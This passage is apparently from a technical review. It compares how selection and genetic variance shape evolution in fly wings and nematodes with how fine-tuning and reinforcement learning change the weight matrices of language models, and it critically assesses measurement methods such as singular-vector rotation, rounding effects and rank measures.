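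They prefer the idea that selection on combinations of traits shaped both development and divergence, perhaps by favouring wing shapes that suit a fly's size. The evidence for that is indirect. Across species, shape changes with size along a direction in which shape also varies a lot within species. But when they removed the size-related part of the divergence, mutational variance still predicted the rest with a slope of 0.71, so scaling with size can't be the whole explanation.

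### Measuring the fitness of flies with unusual wings

In 2026, two studies offered new answers to the paradox. Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, looked for the missing link between wings and fitness with a larger experiment. They put an unmated *D. melanogaster* in a vial with a rival of the same sex and a possible mate, both carrying a mutation for brown eyes. They removed the adults after two days and later counted the offspring by eye colour. Red-eyed offspring came from the test fly and brown-eyed ones from its rival. They scored 91,632 offspring from 2,110 parents and had complete wing and fitness records for 1,806 flies.

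Flies with wings further from the average had fewer offspring. This stabilising selection appeared in nearly every dimension of wing shape and was stronger in dimensions with more variance. It was about ten times as strong in males as in females. Brändén and De Lisle think this sex difference explains why Rohner and Berger, who measured reproduction only in females, found nothing.

They give three reasons for thinking that the selection is apparent, caused by genes with harmful effects elsewhere:

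- The flies came from a line that had spent over 500 generations in small vials, where flight hardly matters.
- Pleiotropy predicts stronger selection where there is more variance, because gene variants with large effects on wings probably have large effects on other traits too.
- Twenty-nine flies that lacked a cross-vein, a gross defect, were no less fit than normal flies.

The last of these is weak evidence because it comes from so few flies. The interval around the estimate is wide enough that the defect could still reduce the odds that an offspring belonged to the tested fly by about 60 per cent.

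To see whether selection of this strength could hold wings still for 40 million years, they used a model in which all species share one optimum. Drift pushes the species apart, and selection pulls each one back towards the optimum at a rate α. The variance among species then levels off at

G/(2αNₑ).

With α estimated at 0.00017, the model matches the observed variance among species if the effective population size is 140, though the uncertainty in the selection estimate allows sizes up to about 5,000. Without selection, the effective population size would have to be nearly 20 million. Estimates for real flies range from under 200 for one wild species to over a million for *D. melanogaster*.

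The model explains the slowness of divergence better than its overlap with genetic variance. Under the model, species would lose half of any difference from the optimum in about 4,000 generations, or 400 years, yet related flies still resemble one another after millions of years. Brändén and De Lisle acknowledge this and suggest that the optimum moves or that there are several. A fixed optimum also fits poorly with apparent selection, in which selection acts on harmful mutations and not on wing shape itself. Selection would then act against wings far from the population's current average, which could still drift slowly, as it does in Jiang and Zhang's model.

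The model also assumes that selection pulls populations back equally fast in every direction. In Lande's equation the pull is proportional to the genetic variance, so if fitness were equally curved in every direction, G would cancel out of the formula and species would differ no more along gmax than along any other axis. Brändén and De Lisle say that their selection estimates can't explain why some dimensions of wing shape have stayed so variable, and suspect that development is the main reason.

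### Selection on wing size alone

Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, argues that selection on a single trait could produce the whole pattern. In his simulations, natural selection acted only on wing size, but each mutation affected both size and shape, in the proportions given by the real M matrix. Twenty populations of 500 individuals evolved for 20,000 generations, each with an optimum size that moved at its own constant speed. Both the genetic variance within populations and the divergence between them were greatest in the directions with the most mutational variance, even when he left size out of the comparison.

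Shape diverged slowly because selection on size kept removing mutations that would also have changed shape. With strong selection, shape diverged about 100 times more slowly than under drift. Another factor of 100 remains unexplained. Cai says stronger selection, or a slower-moving optimum, could slow divergence further.

His evidence that size is the target of selection comes from the ratio of genetic variance to mutational variance. Under drift, this ratio would be 2Nₑ for every trait, and selection lowers it most in the trait under selection. In Houle and colleagues' data, the ratio for wing size is 72, the lowest of all 25 traits, while the median for shape traits is 347. The overlap alone doesn't identify the target, because the simulations produced it equally well when selection acted on a shape trait.

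Cai also compared his model with selection on trait combinations, the explanation Rohner and Berger prefer. If selection favours the combinations that mutation produces most, G should be about as elongated as M. If selection acts only on size, as in Cai's model, G should be shorter along the leading axis of M, which size dominates. In two independent sets of fly data, G is less elongated than M. It is even less elongated than Cai's model predicts, which suggests that selection acts on other traits too.

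The two 2026 studies agree that wings have plenty of genetic variation and that selection restrains wing shape through genes shared with other traits, even if shape itself has little effect on fitness. Cai attributes this restraint mainly to selection on wing size, while Brändén and De Lisle attribute it to selection on unmeasured traits that affect fitness directly. Their experiment partly tests these explanations, because they repeated the analysis with wing size held constant. Selection against unusual shapes was only about 13 per cent weaker, so selection on size explains little of the selection they measured. But their flies hardly needed to fly, and if wing size matters mainly for flight, selection on it could be much stronger in the wild.

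Both accounts also take the pattern of mutation as given. Cai's model assumes that M stays stable over tens of millions of years, but biologists have not measured M directly in distant lineages to confirm this. If past selection gave M its present shape, then selection is still the deeper reason why divergence and variation coincide.

### Fifty generations in salt

In a laboratory population, biologists can measure G and selection before watching the population evolve. Mallard, Afonso and colleagues (2023), in *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, did this with the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They took a genetically mixed population that had spent 140 generations in a low-salt medium and split it into three populations of about 10,000 worms. They raised the salt concentration in small steps over 35 generations to twelve times its original level, then held it there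 for another 15.

The traits were body size and the six rates at which worms switch between staying still, moving forwards and moving backwards. The researchers estimated G from 186 inbred lines from the ancestral population and 164 from the three evolved ones. In high salt, gmax accounted for about 75 per cent of the ancestral population's genetic variance. It separated worms that often started moving from worms that often stopped or reversed.

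All three populations became fitter in high salt and changed in much the same way, with worms starting to move more readily and stopping less. One axis accounted for 95 per cent of the differences among the ancestral and evolved populations. Based on the published coefficients, it was about 15 degrees from gmax, compared with about 71 degrees expected by chance for seven traits. Drift could also have moved the populations along gmax, but each would have gone one way or the other at random, and drift wouldn't have made them fitter.

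The ancestors had 93 per cent as much genetic variance along the axis of divergence as along gmax. This is less striking than the angle, because the figure was still between 80 and 91 per cent when the researchers shuffled the inbred lines, which destroys real genetic differences.

Mallard and colleagues measured selection by comparing how many offspring ancestral lines produced in high salt. The genetic covariance between a trait and the number of offspring predicts how far that trait will change in one generation, whether selection acts on it directly or through other traits. The predicted changes were in nearly the same direction as the actual changes after 50 generations, but the actual changes were on average only 3.5 times as large as those predicted for a single generation. Selection can't have continued at its initial strength, because the 15 generations at full salinity alone would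 then have produced more change than that.

They then used the ancestral G matrix to separate direct selection on each trait from selection through correlated traits. The best estimates of the selection gradient lie about 74 degrees from gmax, no closer than a random direction would. If those estimates are right, G turned the response most of the way towards gmax, as Lande's equation predicts when one axis holds three quarters of the variance. However, when they allowed for uncertainty in both G and the measurements of selection, they couldn't distinguish any of the gradients from zero. The experiment shows that evolution followed gmax for 50 generations, but not how closely selection itself was aligned with gmax.

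The evolved populations also lost about half of their genetic variance during the experiment, whereas drift should have removed less than 5 per cent. The main axis of change in G lay about 11 degrees from gmax, so the populations lost variance mostly in the direction where they had the most, as the theory of selection without new mutation predicts.

Body size gives the clearest sign that a lack of variation limited the worms' evolution. Salt shrinks them, and selection appeared to favour larger worms that went from still to backward movement more often and from still to forward movement less often. In the ancestral population, however, those three traits tended to increase together, so few worms had the favoured combination. Body size, measured in high salt, changed in only one of the three populations. Mallard and colleagues suspect that the ancestral population had some variation in the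 favoured direction but lost it by drift while the salt was still rising.

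## Weight changes measured in released models

Biologists have to estimate G from a limited number of relatives, but anyone who has a language model's weights from before and after post-training can compute the weight update exactly, apart from rounding. Researchers have done this for dozens of models. In most of them, post-training barely changes the leading singular vectors and values of the pretrained matrices, and reinforcement learning changes them less than SFT does. But reinforcement learning updates are often around a hundred times smaller, and a small enough update would leave the leading directions in place whatever its direction. Much of the published difference between the methods therefore reflects the size of the updates rather than their direction.

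### An early result from LoRA

In the 2021 paper that introduced LoRA, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft compared a weight update with the pretrained matrix it modified, an attention matrix from the middle of GPT-3. They measured how strongly the pretrained matrix already connected the update's four strongest input directions to its four strongest output directions. This connection was about 16 times as strong as one between random directions, but only about 1.5 per cent as strong as the connection between the matrix's own four strongest input and output directions. The update was roughly 20 times as large as the connection it added to.

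The LoRA paper concluded that fine-tuning amplifies directions that pretraining had learned but not emphasised. That counts against the weight version of the hypothesis, which predicts that updates lie in the principal directions. But a LoRA update can use only a few directions by design, so the result did not show what happens when training can change every weight.

### Ways to describe a weight update

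Zhu and colleagues measure rotation with principal angles. They compare the subspace spanned by a matrix's k leading singular vectors before training with the subspace spanned by its k leading singular vectors afterwards. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on up to k angles. For k = 2, if training leaves one leading direction in place and tilts the other 10 degrees out of their original plane, the angles are 0 and 10 degrees. If training only swaps the two directions, both angles are 0. The sum of the squared cosines of these angles is Krzanowski's index.

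They measure the drift of the singular values by treating them as a vector and dividing the length of its change by its original length. If a matrix's singular values go from 3 and 1 to 3.1 and 1, they have drifted by about 3 per cent.

They also calculate what share of the weights whose stored values changed are principal weights, the entries that are largest when the matrix is rebuilt from its leading singular vectors. If principal weights make up 30 per cent of the matrix, they would make up 30 per cent of the changed weights by chance.

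Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, instead write the update in the pretrained matrix's own singular directions:

P = UᵀΔWV,

where the columns of U and V are the pretrained output and input singular vectors. The entry of P in row i and column j gives the change in the connection from input direction j to output direction i. Entries on the diagonal strengthen or weaken connections that the matrix already had, and entries off the diagonal connect its input directions to different outputs. Suppose P is

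[[0.3, 0.1], [0.2, 0]].

The diagonal then accounts for 0.09 of the total squared size of 0.14, or 64 per cent. Part of an update can also fall outside P. A matrix with more inputs than outputs has too few singular vectors to cover all its input directions, and P excludes any change in how the matrix acts on the remaining directions.

Testing the weight version of the hypothesis requires a slightly different measurement, one that compares the share of the update's squared size in the leading singular directions with the share for a random update. Rotation and drift describe the matrix after training, not where the update lies. The off-diagonal part of P mixes connections between the strongest directions with connections between the weakest, and principal weights are only a proxy for curvature.

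### The contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues compared released models with their starting points. SFT left between 0.6 and 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning between 36 and 92 per cent. The closest to a controlled comparison is between two models that another group trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, which do about equally well on mathematics. In this pair, SFT left 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged and reinforcement learning 68.3 per cent. SFT also rotated the leading subspaces more and changed the singular values more. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than expected by chance.

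In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same measures to on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but a stronger teacher model gives feedback on every token, so the student gets about as much guidance as in SFT. Their main comparison used Qwen3 8B and mathematics problems.

| Measure | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
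|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation in a representative layer | over 10° | about 1° | under 0.5° |
| Drift of singular values, order of magnitude | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

Distillation remained in the middle of the three methods with a different teacher, student size or subject, leaving 49 to 57 per cent of weights unchanged. But the SFT update was measured from the base model and the other two from the SFT model, so the table compares stages of training as well as methods.

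The evidence that SFT targets principal weights is weaker than the evidence that reinforcement learning avoids them. Zhu and colleagues plot the layer-by-layer overlap for reinforcement learning, but for SFT they cite earlier methods that restrict training to principal weights or directions. The overlap measure could also hardly show such targeting, because SFT changed about 93 per cent of the weights in Shen and colleagues' comparison. Even if it had changed every principal weight, principal weights would make up only 32 per cent of the changed weights, compared with 30 per cent by chance.

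Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern of small rotations and avoided principal weights in models trained as agents and in two models that they label RLHF. One of these two was trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model. Both methods learn from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the label is questionable. This is also a problem for the theory, because its argument from a KL limit assumes that the model learns from its own current answers. If methods that don't meet this assumption produce the same pattern, a simpler common cause, such as small updates, becomes more plausible.

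Separate runs also tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code or mixed data. For each pair of runs, they calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one changed. The index averaged about 0.58 in a middle layer, compared with about 0.43 for two runs that changed weights at random. If each run changes 60 per cent of the weights, an index of 0.58 means that both runs changed 44 per cent of them, compared with 36 per cent by chance.

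### What rounding hides

Developers usually release models in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values in this format grows with the size of the number. A change of 0.0001 alters the stored value of a weight of 0.01, where the gap is about 0.00006, but is rounded away in a weight of 0.1, where the gap is about 0.0005. Zhu and colleagues trained with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.000001, which moves a weight by roughly that amount per step. Adam would have to move the smaller weight in one direction for about 30 steps before its stored value changed, and the larger weight for about 240.

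An update spread evenly over a matrix would therefore appear to favour small weights. It would also appear to avoid principal weights, which tend to be large. Shen and colleagues' averages imply that small weights changed far more often than others did:

| Method | Share of the smallest 30% of weights that changed | Share of the other weights that changed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99% | 90% |
| On-policy distillation | 83% | 31% |
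| RLVR | 68% | 11% |

Zhu and colleagues saw the same preference for small weights, and found that many of the principal weights that reinforcement learning changed were small. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They think rounding exaggerates a real preference for certain regions of the matrix. Their best evidence is that the changed weights form stripes, along rows in the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer and along columns in its output matrix. Rounding alone would produce stripes only if the small weights also lay in stripes. The Jaccard index is less convincing, because its chance value is calculated as if all weights were equally likely to change. Two runs that merely changed the same small weights would score above 0.43.

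Ordinary fine-tuning can look just as sparse. In the first runs reported in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026), which kept the weights in bfloat16 throughout training, 77 to 98 per cent of the weights never changed. In later runs that stored the weights at higher precision, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. The share of unchanged weights depends heavily on numerical precision and step size, so we can't treat it as a signature of reinforcement learning.

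### How much the size of the update explains

Rounding matters less for rotation and drift, but both depend on update size. Qi and colleagues measured update size as a fraction of pretrained weight size in 12 training chains from eight model families. SFT updates ranged from 0.6 to 29 per cent. Reinforcement learning and DPO updates that followed SFT ranged from 0.03 to 0.7 per cent.

One of the chains contains the Qwen3 8B model for which Zhu and colleagues plotted rotation and drift. SFT changed its weights by 29 per cent, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed them by 0.2 per cent. Wedin's theorem limits the rotation of the leading subspace in proportion to the size of the update, so the limit was about 145 times as high for SFT, even if neither update was biased towards or away from that subspace.

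Qi and colleagues also recorded the largest change in any of a matrix's singular values, relative to the matrix's leading singular value. Dividing this ratio by the size of the update roughly corrects for update size.

| Base model | Training | Update size | Largest change in a singular value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 29.0% | 8.63% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.10 |
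| MiMo 7B | SFT | 18.9% | 1.60% | 0.08 |
| MiMo 7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.10 |
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT | 7.3% | 0.62% | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.10 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | SFT | 3.0% | 0.24% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.10 |

The figures for the smaller updates have only one significant digit, so the ratios are approximate, but the difference between the methods nearly disappears for three of the four models. In the fourth, Qwen3 8B, SFT moved the singular values about three times as far as reinforcement learning did, relative to the size of the update. In another chain, where a small Qwen model learned to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek R1, the ratio was 0.41.

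Reinforcement learning can make small updates even when it doesn't follow SFT. MiMo 7B's developers also applied it directly to their base model, and the update was still only 0.2 per cent. That update raised the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 9.6 to 49.7 per cent. SFT on the same base model raised the score to 65.6 per cent with an update nearly a hundred times as large.

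Qi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm alone does not clearly determine an update's geometry. They cite the two models trained from Qwen3 14B, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, whose updates they found nearly identical in direction and size, at about 8 per cent each. But they may have measured both updates from the wrong starting model. They subtracted the weights of Qwen3-14B, which its developer had already post-trained, whereas Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base as the parent of both models. Zhu and colleagues also found 68.3 per cent of the reinforcement learning model's weights identical to that base, which would be very unlikely after a change of 8 per cent. If the base model is the parent, both measured updates consist mostly of the difference between two Qwen releases and would look alike whatever the training method.

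The same thing may have happened with a web research agent. The two groups again list different parent models for it, and Qi and colleagues again report an update of about 8 per cent. The other reinforcement learning updates that Qi and colleagues measured are all 0.7 per cent or smaller.

Such errors are easy to miss. Altaf found that the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, so the two did not share a random initialization. The difference between them still resembled an ordinary fine-tuning update on the usual measures. An intermediate checkpoint had a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the SFT model.

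Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, also report that SFT and reinforcement learning rotate singular vectors almost identically. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model on a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24, and the rotation curves for the two methods overlapped. But reinforcement learning started from the SFT model. If both curves show the angle from the original base model, they would overlap even if reinforcement learning had rotated nothing. Because of this, and because the manuscript still contains drafting notes, the paper is only weak evidence that the two methods have the same effect.

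### Large updates and the leading directions

Small updates leave the leading directions in place whether or not training prefers them, so large updates are a better test. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines both small and large updates. The language models it studies, from BERT to DeBERTa, are older than today's chat models, and other researchers had fine-tuned them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It also covers image classifiers and models of brain recordings.

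Yu and colleagues compared each leading singular vector before and after fine-tuning and found that most had barely moved, mainly because the updates were small compared with the pretrained weights. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT distorts the leading directions, but the apparent contradiction is partly about scale. A rotation of 10 degrees looks large next to the half a degree that reinforcement learning produces, but its cosine is 0.985, which is close to perfect stability on Yu and colleagues' scale. The tasks also differ. Sorting sentence pairs into three classes requires much less learning than writing long chains of reasoning, which Qwen3 8B learned to do in the SFT run that changed its weights by 29 per cent.

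In some matrices, the update's largest singular value was about as large as the pretrained matrix's, yet the leading singular vector stayed in place. Yu and colleagues found that these updates overlapped strongly with the pretrained leading direction, as the weight version of the hypothesis predicts. However, an update that large would almost certainly have moved the leading vector unless it pointed along it, so selecting matrices where the vector stayed in place almost guarantees the overlap. To tell whether training prefers that direction, we would need to know how often large updates overlap with it across all matrices.

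The overlap was also limited to the first few directions. The cosine between the update's hundredth singular vector and the pretrained matrix's hundredth never exceeded 0.1. This comparison can miss overlap, because an update's hundredth direction might coincide with the pretrained matrix's ninetieth and still score zero. The stability of the singular vectors did not predict how well a fine-tuned model performed.

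Qi and colleagues' decomposition gives clearer support for the weight version, but only in two SFT runs. The diagonal of P held 15 per cent of the squared size of the update in Qwen3 8B and 20 per cent in the small model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. A random update would put about 0.02 per cent there in a model as wide as Qwen3 8B. They describe these diagonal changes as a nearly uniform rescaling of the singular values. Uniform rescaling adds a multiple of the pretrained matrix to itself, so most of this part of the update lies along the principal directions, where the matrix is already strong. In the other nine SFT runs and all 17 reinforcement learning and preference training runs, the diagonal held at most about 1 per cent.

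The rescaling also explains why Qi and colleagues found spectra almost unchanged after such large updates. They measured the cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after training, and it was at least 0.9999 in every case. Uniform rescaling doesn't affect this measure, so it would be exactly 1 even if every singular value doubled.

### Directions that different methods share

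Updates from different methods can resemble one another even if none of them follows the pretrained principal directions. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) used six methods to train the same Qwen3 4B model on mathematics solutions generated in advance by a stronger model. The methods included plain SFT, training on only the correct solutions, weighting solutions by their reward, DPO, and "offline GRPO", which weights each solution by how its reward compares with the average for the same problem. The starting model had already been post-trained, and all six runs used LoRA on the attention layers.

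The table compares the strongest input direction and the strongest output direction of the updates with those of SFT and its two closest relatives. Each value is an average cosine.

| Method compared | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, correct solutions only, reward weighting | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Offline GRPO | 0.99–1.00 | 0.78–0.80 |
| SFT with less weight on unlikely tokens | 0.94 | 0.64–0.67 |
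| DPO | 0.66–0.70 | 0.11 |

All the methods except DPO seem to share input directions, largely because their LoRA updates began from the same random start. LoRA writes an update as the product of two small matrices, BA, where A selects input directions and starts out random, while B starts at zero. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated the same method from a different random start at a low learning rate, the input directions had a cosine of only 0.07, but the output directions still agreed at 0.99. The shared output directions therefore probably reflect the model and the data.

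DPO's distance from the other methods is hard to interpret because it used a tenth of their learning rate and about a fortieth of their training examples. A comparison of two versions of GRPO is more informative. With fixed answers, 67 per cent of the update's length was perpendicular to the SFT update, compared with 99.8 per cent when the model generated its own answers during training. Both runs had the same random start as SFT, which suggests that the source of the answers affects the update's direction more than how the method uses rewards. But the learning rates differed, and Nikolich and colleagues found that a tenfold change in learning rate alone reduced the cosine between two updates to about 0.55.

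When reinforcement learning follows SFT, it usually doesn't continue in the same direction. Qi and colleagues compared the off-diagonal parts of the two updates in 12 such sequences and found a cosine close to zero in all of them. It was more negative than chance in six sequences, meaning that reinforcement learning slightly reversed what SFT had done, and more positive than chance in three.

The training data also affects the direction of the weight updates. Altaf fully fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles or computer code, and compared the 16 leading output directions of the updates. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.02 to 0.04, runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.51, and runs on different kinds scored 0.12 to 0.22. The starting model and the training process therefore push updates for very different tasks towards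 partly the same output directions, as in Zhu and colleagues' comparison of changed weights. Altaf's measure doesn't depend on which weights are so large that rounding erases their changes.

### Rank measures need a noise baseline

Researchers often summarise an update by its rank, the number of independent directions it uses. Nearly every real update has full rank, so they also use measures that account for the sizes of the singular values. These measures can disagree on whether the same matrix is high-rank or low-rank. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Counting the singular values that are at least 1 per cent of the largest gives 100. Stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square, gives 199/100, or about 2.

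Altaf showed how much the choice of measure matters by comparing each measure with its value for random noise. After SFT of Qwen2.5 0.5B, 97.3 per cent of the update's singular values passed the 1 per cent threshold, compared with 99.6 per cent for noise, so by this measure the update is spread over almost as many directions as noise. But its stable rank was 0.097 of the maximum, compared with 0.436 for noise, and its leading direction held 4.2 per cent of the squared size, compared with 0.6 per cent. The update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. It was more concentrated than the pretrained weights, whose stable rank was 0.178 of the maximum.

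Noise is a weak baseline, so Altaf also trained the same model on other material. Wikipedia articles gave a stable rank of 0.093 and code gave 0.094, both close to the value for instructions. Wikipedia text with its words in random order gave the most concentrated update, at 0.042. DPO on real preferences gave 0.053. When Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, the model learned no preference, but the stable rank was similar, at 0.055. A concentrated update therefore does not show that a model has learned to follow instructions or preferences, or that the update's strongest directions are the ones that pretraining made large.

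The measured rank of a very small update may mostly reflect rounding. In OLMo 2 1B, only 13 per cent of the directions in the DPO update and 3 per cent of those in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than rounding alone could have produced.

The rank of the whole weight matrix is even less informative about training. Altaf added random noise to Qwen3 0.6B, matching the size of its real post-training update. One common rank measure changed by only half a per cent, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5 per cent to about 5 per cent. A nearly unchanged rank is therefore not evidence that post-training is superficial, though other researchers had taken it as such. For the same reason, Qi and colleagues' finding that stable rank hardly changes in their 12 chains isn't evidence that training preserves the structure of the pretrained matrices.

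The outside part of Qi and colleagues' decomposition also needs to be compared with chance. After SFT, it held 26.5 per cent of the squared size of the update in OLMo 2 7B, on average across matrices, and 49.2 per cent in Mistral 7B. Because of the matrices' shapes, a random update would have about 27 per cent outside in OLMo 2 and about 52 per cent in Mistral, so these figures don't show that training favours directions the pretrained layers ignored. In Qwen3 8B, where SFT made the largest update, the outside part held 39.7 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for a random update. The Qwen3 update stayed within the pretrained singular directions more than a random one would, partly because of the rescaling along the diagonal.

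## Experiments that alter the weights or the training

Comparing a model's weights before and after training shows which weights and directions changed, but not whether training had to change them. To test that, researchers have altered the weights before training, limited training to certain weights or directions, and removed parts of the update after training.

Discussions of these experiments often conflate three claims about a direction in weight space: that ordinary training moves the weights along it, that changes along it alone give most of the improvement, and that changes along it damage an ability the model already had.

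The direction that training follows by default can differ from those that are sufficient for learning a new task or harmful to an old skill. Suppose a model has two weights, its score on a new task rises with their sum, and an old skill depends on the first weight keeping its value. Training on the new task changes both weights equally, so the default direction is (1, 1). Changing either weight alone would be enough to learn the task, but changing the first harms the old skill. Finding that changing the second weight is sufficient and harmless therefore wouldn't show that training changes only that weight. The weight version of the hypothesis is about which directions training follows by default, whereas most of the experiments test which directions are sufficient or harmful.

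### Rotating a layer without changing its output

Separate reinforcement learning runs from the same model tend to change the same entries of its weight matrices. To test whether the pretrained weights cause this, Zhu and colleagues edited two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training, without changing the model's outputs. In each attention head, a value matrix produces a short list of numbers, which an output matrix then transforms. Zhu and colleagues rotated both matrices in layers 20 and 25 so that the rotations cancelled, and in layer 20 they also shuffled the order of the heads.

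They then trained the edited model and compared which entries changed with those that changed in a run from the original model. In the two edited layers, the overlap fell to chance level. In the other layers, it stayed as high as between two runs from the original model. The shared locations therefore depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged, not on something fixed, such as training software that always favours the same rows.

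The experiment by Zhu and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that the model's pretrained geometry steers the update. After the weights are rotated or the heads are shuffled, the overlap in locations would collapse even if training changed the model's function in exactly the same way as before. A rotation changes the coordinates in which the weights are written. For example, an update that changes two coordinates by (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71) after a rotation of 45 degrees, so both entries change although the effect on the layer's output is identical. Shuffling the heads likewise moves an identical update to different columns.

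The edits also preserve every singular value and rotate the singular vectors along with the coordinates, so the principal directions stay the same but are expressed in new coordinates. Because the edits move the small weights or mix them with larger ones, the result would have been the same if the shared locations were only the places where weights are small enough that rounding doesn't hide a change. Zhu and colleagues compared only the locations of the updates. A test of directions would rotate the finished update back into the original coordinates and compare it with the update from an unedited model.

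Yu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on randomly assigned labels, without altering the pretrained weights beforehand. The leading singular vectors changed substantially, whereas they had barely moved with real labels. The leading directions of a pretrained matrix therefore don't stay fixed for every task. However, memorising random labels may require a larger update, and a larger update can rotate the singular vectors more simply because of its size.

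### Training only some of the weights

Zhu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, updating only some of its weights. They chose these weights from the pretrained matrices before training. The table gives the average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights that could change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
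|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal weights | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal weights | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small weights | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small weights | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random choice of the same number | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest average both times, and the model's outputs moved away from those of the starting model more slowly. But training the other half of the weights scored only about 1.5 points higher, and the order reversed on some benchmarks. After 320 steps, training the principal weights gave the higher score on MATH-500, 83.6 to 82.7. The 74 per cent mask has a random control but the two halves don't, so we can't tell whether training the principal weights is worse than training an arbitrary half or training the others is better.

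The slower change suggests that training the principal weights is less effective at this learning rate, not that changing them is harmful. These weights tend to be large, so rounding hides more of their small changes. They are also individual entries of a matrix, so an update confined to them can still point in many non-principal directions.

Experiments with PiSSA come closer to testing the directions themselves. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts its two small matrices from the leading singular components of the pretrained matrix, so training begins by modifying those components. Zhu and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA under reinforcement learning, using three ranks and three learning rates on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and one rank on Llama 3.2 3B. PiSSA gave no clear benefit, and its performance often collapsed early at the higher learning rates.

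They attribute the collapses to forcing updates into principal directions, but the two methods also differ in how far a single step moves the weights. One of LoRA's matrices starts at zero, while both of PiSSA's are initially scaled by large singular values. Suppose each matrix were a single number, with LoRA starting at 0 and 1 and PiSSA at 3 and 3. If training adds 0.01 to each number, LoRA's product changes by about 0.01 and PiSSA's by about 0.06. A better control would start from minor singular directions, with its small matrices scaled to the same size as PiSSA's.

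Starting from the principal directions sometimes gives better results. Yu and colleagues list scores for DeBERTa after supervised training on eight sentence-level tasks. PiSSA, which starts from those directions, averaged 89.8, while LoRA averaged 88.5 to 88.6 with the same number of trainable parameters.

### Adding and forbidding principal directions

In *GCPO*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined individual reinforcement learning steps rather than the total update. They measured the share of each step's squared size that involved a matrix's leading input or output directions. In Qwen3 8B this share averaged 6.2 per cent, which they consider consistent with earlier evidence that reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions.

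Whether 6.2 per cent is low depends on how many directions count as principal. With eight on each side, as in the paper's training method, a random step would have a share of about half a per cent. With 64, the largest number tested, it would have about 4 per cent. If the 6.2 per cent was measured with either number, ordinary training steps overlapped with the principal directions more than random steps would, even though most of each step lay elsewhere. That would modestly support the weight version as a claim about what training does by default.

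In some runs, the overlap rose sharply before accuracy fell. To test whether the overlap could cause such a fall, Yang and colleagues took an update from step 150 of a run that trained Qwen3 8B to call software tools. They enlarged or shrank the part that overlapped with the principal directions, then rescaled each layer's update to its original size. Accuracy fell steadily as they enlarged the overlapping part and rose when they removed it. Adding a change in the principal subspace also did much more damage than adding one of equal size in a random subspace. They found the same trend on mathematics and, with GLM4 9B, on code.

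This is the most direct evidence that disturbing principal directions is harmful, because it controls for the size of the weight change, but it doesn't control for the size of the change in the layer's output. Pretraining partly aligns the directions that a layer amplifies with those along which its inputs vary, so a weight change of a given size probably alters the output more in a principal direction. Comparing the interventions at equal KL divergence would show whether disturbing principal directions is more harmful in itself or only because it changes the output more. Training had also barely improved the model used in the experiment, raising its accuracy from 56.5 to 56.9 per cent.

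The training method GCPO prevents any change to how a layer responds to its eight leading input directions or writes to its eight leading output directions. It was compared with other restrictions by training GLM4 9B on mathematics.

| Where training could change the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 66.5% |
| Anywhere, using LoRA | 72.3% |
| Only outside the principal subspaces | 74.6% |
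| Only in a random subspace | 66.5% |
| Only in the principal subspaces | 62.6% |

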